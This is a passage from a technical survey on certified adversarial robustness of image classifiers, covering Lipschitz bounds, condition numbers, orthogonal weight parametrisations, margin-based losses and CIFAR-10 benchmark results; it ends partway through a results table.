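Training can also make the product bound exact for deep linear networks while the condition numbers of their weight matrices grow without limit. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) showed this for linearly separable data in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*. As training continues, one singular value of each matrix comes to dominate the others, and each layer's strongest output direction lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most.

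The derivation also requires invertible matrices. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 has σmin = 0, so σmax/σmin is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee. Under the definition in the first section, which excludes zero singular values, its condition number is 1, but the bound can still be loose. For example, with u = (0.1, 0.995) the score is 0.1a, and the bound is ten times too large.

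### Capping a singular value

If we lower the larger singular value of W from 2 to 0.5, the two singular values become equal. The effect on the radius depends on the output direction u. The table gives the results at the input (1, 1).

| Output direction u | Score before | Certified radius before | Robust radius before | Score after | Certified radius after | Robust radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
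| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.26 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For u = (0, 1), the cap leaves the classifier unchanged because the score does not depend on the stretched direction, and the certified radius grows fourfold. For u = (1, 0), the score and the bound fall by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change. For u = (0.6, 0.8), the cap rotates the decision boundary, moving it away from (1, 1) but across (1, −1), where the score changes from 0.8 to −0.1 and the label flips. Capping singular values after training can therefore reduce accuracy, so networks usually have to be trained with the cap in place.

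### Why ReLU layers lose slope

In the two-neuron network, the first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so its condition number is 1. The certified l2 radius of 0.32 at (1, 0) is exact because both neurons stay active out to the boundary. But at (0, 1), where the second neuron is inactive, the certified radius is 0.632, while the exact radius is 0.707.

The gradient, the vector of the score's slopes in each input coordinate, explains this loss. Its length is the slope in the steepest direction. To compute it, a program starts with the output weights and works back through the layers, multiplying by each weight matrix and by the slope of each neuron. An inactive ReLU has slope zero, so it sets one entry of the vector to zero. If all spectral norms are 1, no step can increase the vector's length, so later steps can't restore any length lost earlier.

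*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that under this restriction, a network whose gradient has length 1 at almost every input must be linear. The theorem applies to networks with a single output, spectral norms of at most 1, and activation functions that act on each neuron separately, never decrease and have a slope of at most 1, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The gradient can have length 1 only if no layer shortens it. Every neuron that affects the output must therefore have slope 1 almost everywhere, and a ReLU whose slope is always 1 leaves its input unchanged.

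The absolute value is the simplest function that this theorem rules out. Suppose a classifier has one input a and the score |a| − 1. A ReLU network can compute |a| as ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Its first layer is the column (1, −1) and its output weights are (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. At a = 3 the score and the robust radius are both 2, but the certified radius is 2/2 = 1. Each matrix has a single singular value and therefore a condition number of 1, so the condition numbers do not explain this gap.

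### Activations that keep the gradient's length

Using the absolute value as the activation function removes the loss. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it can flip signs in the gradient but doesn't change the gradient's length. All weights in the example are then 1, and the certified radius at a = 3 is 2, which is exact.

Anil and colleagues proposed a more general activation, GroupSort, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the entries of the gradient, so its length stays the same. With groups of two, GroupSort replaces each pair of values by their maximum and minimum, and they call this version MaxMin. It can compute |a| without loss:

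1. The first layer, with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, turns a = −3 into the pair (−2.12, 2.12).
2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, which gives (2.12, −2.12).
3. The output weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turn this pair into 3.

Both weight vectors have length 1, so the product bound is 1, which equals the true slope. GroupSort is also homogeneous, as Luo and colleagues note, so scaling its input scales its output by the same factor. The certified radius is therefore scale-invariant for GroupSort networks as well.

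MaxMin is one of the Householder activations, which *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) also describes. These activations leave vectors on one side of a plane unchanged and reflect vectors on the other side across it. For MaxMin, the plane contains the pairs with equal entries, and the reflection swaps the two entries.

Networks with these activations can represent a much wider range of functions than ReLU networks with the same limits on their weights. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired. However, their proof limits other matrix norms, and they left the spectral norm case open. Brau and colleagues caution that the result does not immediately carry over to the l2 setting.

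ReLU is not entirely unsuitable either. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate every such function. Some residual layers use ReLU to compute

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b),

where θ is the weight matrix and b the bias. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is a − 2 ReLU(a), which equals −|a|. With a single row θ and no bias, the layer is a Householder activation. The subtraction restores the slope that ReLU alone would lose. Adding the constants of the two branches would give a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, so these layers need their own proof that the constant is 1.

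### Two changes that work best together

Anil and colleagues tested both ingredients in one experiment. They trained small 1-Lipschitz networks to give real images higher scores, on average, than images from a generator network. A larger difference between the averages means the network makes better use of the slope it is allowed.

The experiment by Anil and colleagues measures something close to certified radii. When a classifier has two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score, the absolute value of the score is a certified radius. Béthune and colleagues show that the difference Anil and colleagues measured equals the sum of the two classes' average certified radii, if misclassified images are given negative radii.

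The table compares the results of two ways of limiting the weights. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its largest singular value, so it caps only that value. Björck orthonormalisation moves each matrix towards the nearest one whose singular values are all 1.

| Activation | Handwritten digits, largest value capped | Handwritten digits, all values near 1 | CIFAR-10, largest value capped | CIFAR-10, all values near 1 |
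|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of nine | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

Equalising the singular values helps with every activation, and the sorting activations beat ReLU whether the singular values are capped or equalised. On the digits, MaxMin with a cap does about as well as ReLU with equal singular values, and MaxMin with equal singular values more than doubles the original 0.95. These networks had only three layers, and the goal was a large average score, not accuracy, so the figures don't directly indicate certified accuracy.

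A cap allows all the singular values to be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that spectral normalisation rarely led to this. By contrast, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that three other capped designs, including the residual layer above, become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. They also note that the product bound can be very loose in general but tight when all weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly so.

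Anil and colleagues proved that, in some networks, we can replace every weight matrix with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function. This holds for networks with one output and spectral norms of at most 1 whose gradient has the maximum allowed length, 1, almost everywhere. The gradient can keep this length only by passing through directions with singular value 1, so the smaller singular values have no effect.

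ReLU networks have to lose some of their nonlinearity to keep their slope. Anil and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits with all singular values equal and a total Lipschitz bound of 10. The steepest slope they found in the ReLU network was about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to 10. Tighter limits on the Lipschitz constant also kept more of the ReLU neurons active. In the most extreme case, about a tenth of the neurons were active on every training image, so they added no nonlinearity.

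### A tighter proof or a more distant boundary

We can write the certified radius as a product:

certified radius = robust radius × tightness,

where tightness is a number between 0 and 1. A tighter proof raises only the second factor, so the classifier is no harder to fool. Retraining can also raise the first factor, by moving the boundary further from the inputs.

In the table on capping, the classifier and its robust radius stay the same for u = (0, 1), so the certified radius rises only because the proof gets tighter. For u = (0.6, 0.8), the proof gets tighter and the decision boundary also turns. An exact proof alone would raise the certified radius from 0.8 to 1.26, and turning the boundary raises it further, to 1.4.

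The measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues in the previous section separate the two effects in a trained network. Training for large radii raised the median certified radius by a factor of 85, but the typical distance to the perturbations found by DeepFool rose only from about 1 to about 1.7. I calculated these distances by multiplying the factors in their table. Most of the gain therefore came from a tighter proof, although the network also became somewhat harder to fool.

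For a fixed boundary between two classes, the signed distance to the boundary, described in the previous section, gives the tightest proof of robustness. Béthune and colleagues point out that this score also makes attacks easy. At an input x with score s, the gradient points along the shortest path to the boundary, and a single step of length |s| reaches it. An attacker can therefore find the smallest adversarial perturbation immediately, but no perturbation shorter than |s| changes the class.

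A 1-Lipschitz network can also have a very complicated decision boundary, because the constraint limits only how steeply its scores change. Béthune and colleagues trained one to 99.96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them.

Moving the boundary away from the inputs requires training that rewards large margins, as Brau and colleagues stress. The usual classification loss falls when all the scores of correctly classified images grow, so an unconstrained network can lower it by scaling up its weights, which leaves the boundary where it was. A capped network cannot do this and has to increase its margins in some other way.

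Even with a cap on the Lipschitz constant, the result of training depends on the loss. Multiplying the scores by a constant inside the loss has the same effect as raising the cap. Béthune and colleagues argue that an unconstrained network behaves roughly like a 1-Lipschitz network trained with an extremely large value of this constant.

### Why a low condition number is not enough

A low condition number alone does not guarantee that the certified radius is close to the robust radius, or that the decision boundary is far away. The weight matrices of the ReLU network for |a| have condition numbers of 1, but its certified radius is half its robust radius. The linear classifier 3a + 4b − 5 also has a condition number of 1, and its certified radius is exact everywhere, but the point (1, 0.6) is only 0.08 from the boundary.

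Some researchers have nevertheless made the condition number the main explanation for adversarial examples. Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, start from a standard inequality for an invertible matrix:

‖Wd‖ / ‖Wx‖ ≤ κ(W) × ‖d‖ / ‖x‖.

The condition number of a layer's weight matrix limits the relative change in the layer's output for a given relative change in its input. In *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) prove that a network's condition number is at most the product of its layers' condition numbers times a factor for each activation function. They argue that a relative measure can be more informative because inputs and scores can have any size. They also point out that any matrix whose singular values are all equal has a condition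 number of 1, whatever its scale.

A certified radius is an absolute distance, and the label depends on the margin between the two highest scores. Suppose the last layer is orthogonal, its input has length 20 and the perturbation to that input has length 0.5. The score vector then changes by 2.5 percent of its length. Since the margin can shrink by √2 times the change, this can be enough to change the label if the margin is below 3.5 percent of the vector's length.

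For a linear layer, the relative inequality can't give a larger radius than the spectral norm does. It limits the change in the scores to κ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ times the length of the perturbation, so this factor replaces the Lipschitz constant. Since ‖Wx‖ is at least σmin‖x‖, the factor is at least κσmin, which equals σmax, the spectral norm.

Singh and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, then attacked the networks with l-infinity perturbations made in a single step along the sign of the gradient. In their convolutional network for handwritten digits, the largest condition number of any layer fell from 17.6 to 3.7. Accuracy under attack rose from 19 to 38 percent at a perturbation of 0.2, but only from 2.4 to 2.8 percent at 0.3. They reported no certified radii, margins or spectral norms, so we can't tell which change in the weights caused the improvement.

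Their results also include a counterexample. Adversarial training without the penalty raised the largest condition number to 121.8, seven times that of the ordinary network, but accuracy under attack at a perturbation of 0.2 rose from 19 to 92 percent. The attack was weak, however. With both adversarial training and the penalty, accuracy rose from 96.6 percent at a perturbation of 0.1 to 97.9 percent at 0.3. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation budget, because the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples. Even so, these results are not evidence that a high condition number makes a network easy to fool.

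Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, studied networks after pruning, which sets most of the weights to zero. Pruning tends to lower the norms of the weight matrices, which should help robustness, but heavily pruned networks became easier to attack, and their condition numbers rose sharply. Feng and colleagues concluded that at high pruning rates the condition number becomes the main limit on robustness. They support this with the inequality

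L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W),

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores.

This inequality doesn't support their conclusion. Their proof treats the network as a linear map, for which each score changes by at most ‖W‖ times the length of the perturbation. The difference between two scores therefore changes by at most twice that, so the left-hand side is at most 1, while a condition number is always at least 1. The inequality thus holds for every matrix and doesn't show that a higher condition number makes a network steeper. Removing most of the weights also makes a network worse at separating its classes, and the smaller margins would explain the loss of robustness equally well.

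## How are networks trained to have well-conditioned weights and large margins?

Ordinary training changes the singular values of the weights at every step. Suppose a layer's weight matrix starts as the 2-by-2 identity, and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is the matrix G with rows (1, 0.2) and (0.7, 2). A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × G from the weights, which changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 0.92 and 0.78. Thousands of such steps can make them very unequal.

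Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether they impose the constraint through the loss function, a formula that produces the weights, or the optimiser's update. These methods all control L in the certified radius M/(√2 L), but they do not make the margin M large, so training also needs a loss that favours large margins.

### Penalising the distance from orthogonality

A square matrix W is orthogonal exactly when WᵀW equals the identity matrix I. In *Parseval Networks* (2017), Cisse and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each weight matrix to the training loss:

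(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. This sum equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ of W, so the penalty grows when a singular value is too small as well as when it is too large.

The gradient of the penalty is 2βW(WᵀW − I). With β = 1/2 and a learning rate of 1/2, a gradient step on the penalty alone gives

new W = 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW.

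Brau and colleagues point out that this is one step of the Björck method, which Anil and colleagues used to make all singular values nearly equal. The step leaves the directions that W stretches unchanged and replaces each singular value σ by 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps, and from there its distance from 1 roughly squares at each step. A singular value of 3 becomes −9 after one step and then diverges, so programs first divide the matrix by its spectral norm. A singular value of exactly zero stays at zero.

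Enough steps would make W orthogonal to any desired accuracy, but training has time for only a few after each weight update, and the gradient of the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. A weaker penalty also acts slowly. The update in *Laplacian Networks* (2018), which generalises the Björck step to any β, moves a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.504 when β = 0.01. Cisse and colleagues reduced computation further by updating only 30 percent of the weights at a time.

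These penalties bring the singular values only near 1, and the error compounds with depth. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product bound is 1.63, and assuming L = 1 would give radii 63 percent larger than the bound justifies. Computing a proven upper bound on each spectral norm after training still gives valid radii. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) note in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* that such penalties work with very general architectures but guarantee nothing until they have converged. Cisse and colleagues measured accuracy under attack.

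### Capping the largest singular value

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. The method estimates the norm with the power method, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1 only up to the error of the estimate. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, write that the resulting matrix is ill-conditioned and that the method can shrink the gradients and make training unstable. The division itself does not change the condition number, but nothing in the method raises the small singular values.

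GloRo (Leino and colleagues, 2021) and LiResNet, a residual network from 2023, don't constrain the weights but include the network's Lipschitz bound L in the loss. Training can then lower the loss by reducing the largest singular value of any layer, but raising a small singular value doesn't directly lower it. This discourages a large product of norms but doesn't cap it, so the user has to compute L from the finished weights. Hu and colleagues report that training LiResNet on ImageNet with 16-bit numbers occasionally caused overflow, so they had to use 32-bit numbers, which take more time and memory.

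### Formulas that always give an orthogonal matrix

A reparametrised layer stores a matrix θ of unrestricted parameters and computes its weights as W = Φ(θ), where the formula Φ gives an orthogonal matrix for every allowed θ. Gradient descent updates θ by differentiating through Φ. After training, the program computes W once and stores it, so the finished layer runs as fast as an ordinary one.

The **matrix exponential** starts from A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, whatever θ is. The formula is

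W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

exp(−A) is both the transpose and the inverse of exp(A), so WᵀW = I. For example, if θ is the matrix G from above, then A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and exp(A) is a rotation by 0.5 radians, with rows (0.878, −0.479) and (0.479, 0.878).

A computer has to cut the series off. If we stop after A²/2, the rows become (0.875, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.875), and the matrix stretches every vector by a factor of 1.008. Stopping after A³/6 gives 0.998, and after A⁴/24 it gives 0.9999. More terms bring the layer closer to orthogonality but take more matrix multiplications. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a code library for such layers, divides A by its spectral norm before summing, which keeps the series from overflowing but also fixes the largest rotation angle at one radian.

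The **Cayley transform** uses the same A but a fraction instead of a series:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. Since A is skew-symmetric, the product xᵀAx is zero for every x, so ‖(I + A)x‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖², and I + A cannot map any nonzero vector to zero. Transposing W turns A into −A, so

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors can change places because both contain only I and A, and then everything cancels.

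With the same θ as before, this is easy to check by hand:

1. I − A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and I + A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
2. The determinant of I + A is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its inverse has rows (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8).
3. The product W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).
4. Each row has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the product of the two rows is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

So W is exactly orthogonal, and computing it doesn't require a series. Boissin and colleagues note that the matrix inverse can be a bottleneck for large layers. Another version handles layers whose output is larger than their input.

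Neither the exponential nor the Cayley transform can produce a reflection, such as the matrix that swaps two coordinates. The **block reflector** produces only reflections. Lai and colleagues used it in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The formula is

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

The matrix θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of θ span. Subtracting the projection once would remove that part of the vector, so subtracting it twice reverses the part's sign. The vector's length doesn't change, because the reversed part keeps its length and the part perpendicular to it stays the same.

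Let θ be the single column (1, 2). Then θᵀθ = 5, and W is the identity minus 0.4 times the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its rows are therefore (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which again have length 1 and a dot product of zero. W maps (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, −1) unchanged.

θ must have fewer columns than rows. If it were square and invertible, the projection would be the identity, so W would be −I regardless of θ and training could not change it. Having fewer columns also makes W faster to compute, because the matrix to invert has only as many rows as θ has columns.

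Other formulas turn an invertible matrix θ into an orthogonal one. LOT computes the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ, θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), which requires a matrix square root. Its successor replaces the square root with a Cholesky factorisation, which writes θᵀθ as a triangular matrix times its transpose and is much faster to compute.

### Layers that stay below 1 without being orthogonal

Some layers guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and leave it to training to bring the singular values close to 1. AOL, by Prach and Lampert, divides each column i of the weight matrix W by

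√(the sum over j of |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ).

AOL computes each column's divisor from the entries of WᵀW, which are the dot products of pairs of columns, so the divisor grows with the column's length and its overlap with the other columns. The columns of the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5 don't overlap, so AOL divides them by 2 and 0.5 and gets the identity, whereas spectral normalisation would give singular values of 1 and 0.25. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), both divisors are √(5 + 4) = 3, and the result has singular values 1 and 1/3, just as with spectral normalisation. AOL therefore corrects unequal column lengths but cannot remove the overlap between columns.

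Delattre and colleagues point out that AOL can also divide by too much, which leaves the spectral norm far below 1. Their spectral rescaling replaces WᵀW in the divisor with a higher power of it, computed by repeated squaring, and takes a correspondingly higher root. More squarings bring the spectral norm closer to 1 from below, but they also make the result more like spectral normalisation, which preserves poor conditioning.

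The residual layer from the previous section, x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b), is known as CPL. To prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1, take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δy and Δz be the resulting differences before and after the ReLU, so that Δy = θΔx. The squared length of the output difference is

‖Δx‖² − (4/‖θ‖²) Δy·Δz + (4/‖θ‖⁴) ‖θᵀΔz‖².

The last term is at most (4/‖θ‖²) ‖Δz‖², so the total is at most

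‖Δx‖² − (4/‖θ‖²) Δz·(Δy − Δz).

For ReLU, the product Δz·(Δy − Δz) is never negative, a fact LipSDP also uses, so the norm of the output difference is at most the norm of Δx.

SLL, by Araujo and colleagues, applies the same idea but replaces the single number ‖θ‖² with AOL's separate divisor for each column. In both designs, the residual branch has one hidden layer. Juston and colleagues extend the construction to branches with several layers. They write LipSDP's matrix condition for the whole block, factor the matrix into triangular and diagonal parts, and choose the weights so that the diagonal part never has a negative eigenvalue. The condition that LipSDP checks after training therefore holds throughout training.

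### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

The weights can also start out orthogonal and stay so if every update is a rotation. Let X be the current orthogonal matrix and G the gradient of the loss. We can split XᵀG into a symmetric part, which to first order changes lengths and angles, and a skew-symmetric part S, which only rotates:

S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2.

The projected gradient is XS, the part of G that doesn't lead away from the orthogonal matrices. Following it in a straight line would still leave them slightly, so the update uses the exponential:

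new X = X exp(−η S),

where η is the learning rate. Both factors are orthogonal, and so is their product.

For the identity matrix and the gradient G at the start of this section, S has rows (0, −0.25) and (0.25, 0). With η = 0.1, the new matrix is a rotation by 0.025 radians, with rows (0.9997, 0.025) and (−0.025, 0.9997). Both singular values are still 1, whereas the ordinary step reduced them to 0.92 and 0.78.

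A full matrix exponential takes too long to compute for every layer at every update. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt (2026) relies on the fact that large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so the exponent is usually tiny and a few terms of the series are enough. The number of terms depends on the size of the exponent A = −ηS, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

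| Size of A | Terms used |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | up to A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | up to A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | up to A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full exponential |

This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. An update in the first row of the table can stretch a vector by at most two parts in ten million, but these errors all go in the same direction, so 10,000 updates could add up to 0.2 percent. At the end of each pass through the training data, LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values, and replaces X with UVᵀ, which resets every singular value to 1.

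LipNeXt also averages its weights over time to stabilise training. The direct average of two orthogonal matrices generally isn't orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector to 0.71 of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents of the last several updates, returns to the matrix from before them, and applies half of the sum. Without either the averaging or the periodic reset, certified accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The published pseudocode leaves out the step that makes the exponent skew-symmetric. Reimplementations need to restore it, because the exponential of a matrix that isn't skew-symmetric generally isn't orthogonal.

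The exponential layer from the previous part recomputes the whole rotation from θ at every step, and this rotation can be large. LipNeXt computes only the small change from one step to the next, so it needs fewer terms for the same accuracy.

### What convolutions add

A convolution applies a small block of weights, the kernel, at every position of the image. Written out as a matrix, a convolution with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 rows and as many columns, too many to orthogonalise directly. Making the kernel orthogonal does not guarantee that this matrix is orthogonal, because neighbouring outputs share inputs.

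The kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but its convolution over a sequence of four values has singular values ranging from 0.2 to 1.4. Each output is 0.6 times a value plus 0.8 times the value before it, with the last value treated as coming before the first. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1.4 at every position, while (1, −1, 1, −1) gives outputs of size 0.2. To compensate, Parseval training divides each kernel by a factor that depends on its width, which lowers the largest singular value but does not make the singular values equal.

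The two inputs above are patterns of different frequency. A Fourier transform splits an input into its frequencies. With circular padding, where the edges of the sequence or image wrap round, a convolution multiplies each frequency by its own small matrix, with one row and one column per channel. The singular values of the convolution are those of all these matrices together.

In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021), Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley transform to each small matrix and prove that the result is a real, orthogonal convolution. Other formulas also work. For instance, the example has one channel, so each small matrix is a single complex number, and dividing each number by its absolute value makes all four singular values 1. Transforming back gives the kernel (0.3, 0.9, −0.3, 0.1). The squares of its entries sum to 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.01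 = 1, and its dot products with its own shifted copies are zero, so this convolution preserves length.

The new kernel covers all four positions instead of two. For images, applying kernels as large as the image would be too slow, so these layers work in the Fourier domain. They transform every input, multiply by the stored matrices and transform back, even after training. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 frequencies, so the computation grows with the size of the image as well as the network.

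The guarantee also depends on the padding. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it round, and a longer zero-padded input contains frequencies between the four in the example. At those frequencies, the kernel (0.3, 0.9, −0.3, 0.1) can stretch an input by up to 4.5 percent. Delattre and colleagues prove a correction factor that makes a bound for circular padding valid for zero padding. For a kernel three pixels wide, a 32-pixel image and three squarings in their method, the factor is 1.04 per layer. Boissin and colleagues found that the proof behind SOC, which applies the matrix exponential to convolutions, assumes circular padding, while SOC's code pads with zeros. They could not easily say how this affects the constant.

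Another approach, BCOP, builds an explicit small kernel by combining several tiny orthogonal convolutions into one. The result is orthogonal because each part preserves the length of its input vector. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) extends BCOP to convolutions that skip positions or treat groups of channels separately, which many modern networks use.

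According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet found a way to update a convolution kernel directly while keeping the convolution orthogonal. LipNeXt avoids the problem by using no convolutions. It multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ. Neither the multiplications nor the shifts change the norm of the features, so each layer is exactly 1-Lipschitz, and information spreads further across the image with every layer.

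Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only translates its input and possibly flips the sign. The theorem holds for kernels less than about half as wide as the image, which include the small kernels that most networks use. It can fail for wider kernels, and (0.3, 0.9, −0.3, 0.1) is a counterexample.

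### Computing time and memory

The table compares the extra work that each method adds to an ordinary layer.

| Method | Singular values | Extra work in training | Extra work per input afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | near 1 | a few matrix multiplications per update | none |
| Spectral normalisation | largest near 1, others free | power method at every step | none |
| AOL | at most 1 | one matrix multiplication per step | none |
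| Exponential | 1, up to truncation | several matrix multiplications per step | none |
| Cayley transform | 1 | one matrix inverse per step | none |
| Block reflector | 1 | one smaller inverse per step | none |
| LipNeXt's update | 1, up to truncation | up to five matrix multiplications per update, one decomposition per pass through the data | none |
| Orthogonal convolution in the Fourier domain | 1, with circular padding | one formula per frequency and two Fourier transforms per layer | two Fourier transforms per layer |

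Implementation matters as much as the choice of formula. The original SOC code applies the exponential series to each batch of images as a chain of convolutions, and must store the result of every term for the backward pass. Boissin and colleagues instead compute the kernel's exponential once per update, which gives a larger kernel but needs only one convolution and one stored result. Their explicit orthogonal kernels, based on BCOP, took at most 1.13 times as long as ordinary convolutions on ImageNet with 256 images per batch.

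Hu and colleagues timed ImageNet training on a machine with eight graphics processors. One pass through the data took 5.3 minutes for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and uses block reflectors in the Fourier domain. LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes with one billion parameters and 17.8 minutes with two billion. Part of the difference comes from number formats, since LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's complex numbers use far more memory.

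### Rewarding the margin

With L fixed, training cannot give every image a large margin. If two images of different classes are an l2 distance of 1 apart, the label must change somewhere on the line between them, so their robust radii add up to at most 1. A radius of 0.8 for one leaves at most 0.2 for the other. The loss function therefore determines which images get large margins.

Certified accuracy at radius ε counts the images whose margin is at least √2 Lε. For a 1-Lipschitz network and ε = 36/255, that threshold is 0.2. The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, has no such threshold and rewards every increase in margin. The **offset and temperature loss** adds one. It subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, applies cross-entropy, and multiplies the result by t. With two classes and margin M, this gives

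loss = t × log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

Setting m to √2 Lε puts the threshold at the target radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed the offset, and Prach and Lampert added the temperature. The table shows how much each loss falls per unit of extra margin, which measures how strongly training acts to increase an image's margin.

| Margin | Status at 36/255 | Ordinary loss | m = 0.2, t = 0.1 | m = 0.2, t = 1 |
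|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | wrong label | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | correct, not certified | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | certified | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | certified with room to spare | 0.27 | 0.0003 | 0.31 |

The gradient of the ordinary loss is only twice as large for the wrongly labelled image as for an image already certified at five times the target radius. With an offset and a low temperature, nearly all of the gradient comes from images that miss the target. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss, which is zero for every image whose margin exceeds m. A high temperature keeps enlarging the margins of easy images, which, according to Brau and colleagues, raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

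GloRo adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the second-highest score plus √2 Lε, and the network trains with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the new one. Suppose the scores are 3, 1 and 0 and L is 1. For ε = 1, the extra class scores 1 + 1.41 = 2.41, which is less than 3, so the image is certified. For ε = 1.5, it scores 1 + 2.12 = 3.12, which is the highest score, so the image is not certified. Scaling up the network's scores also scales up L, so it does not lead to more certified images.

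The 2023 LiResNet paper introduced EMMA, a loss that gives each rival class its own offset for each image. It requires a large radius against the rival that is close, whereas a uniform offset requires the same radius against every class. LipNeXt also trains with EMMA. BRONet uses Lai and colleagues' **logit annealing** loss, which reduces the reward for margin on images that already comfortably exceed the target, leaving more of the network's limited capacity for the rest.

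All these losses require a target radius before training, and the choice affects the whole network. Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the radius they planned to test. For ImageNet, they trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. The largest network trained for 36/255 classified 57.0 percent of clean images correctly, and the largest trained for 1 classified 41.0 percent correctly.

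## How much larger do certified radii become in experiments?

The increase depends on the baseline network. The product bound certifies almost nothing for an ordinarily trained network, so any network with conditioned weights and a suitable loss has certified radii many times larger. Comparisons between networks whose Lipschitz constant is already about 1 test conditioning more closely, and the gains there are much smaller.

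### Results on CIFAR-10

The table uses figures that Hu and colleagues collected when they introduced LipNeXt. All networks were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracies are percentages of the test images, and all radii are l2 distances. The last column is the median certified radius, estimated by linear interpolation between the published figures and counting misclassified images as having radius zero.

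| Network | Singular values | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | all 1 | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 0.25 |
| CPL (2022) | capped | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | 0.27 |
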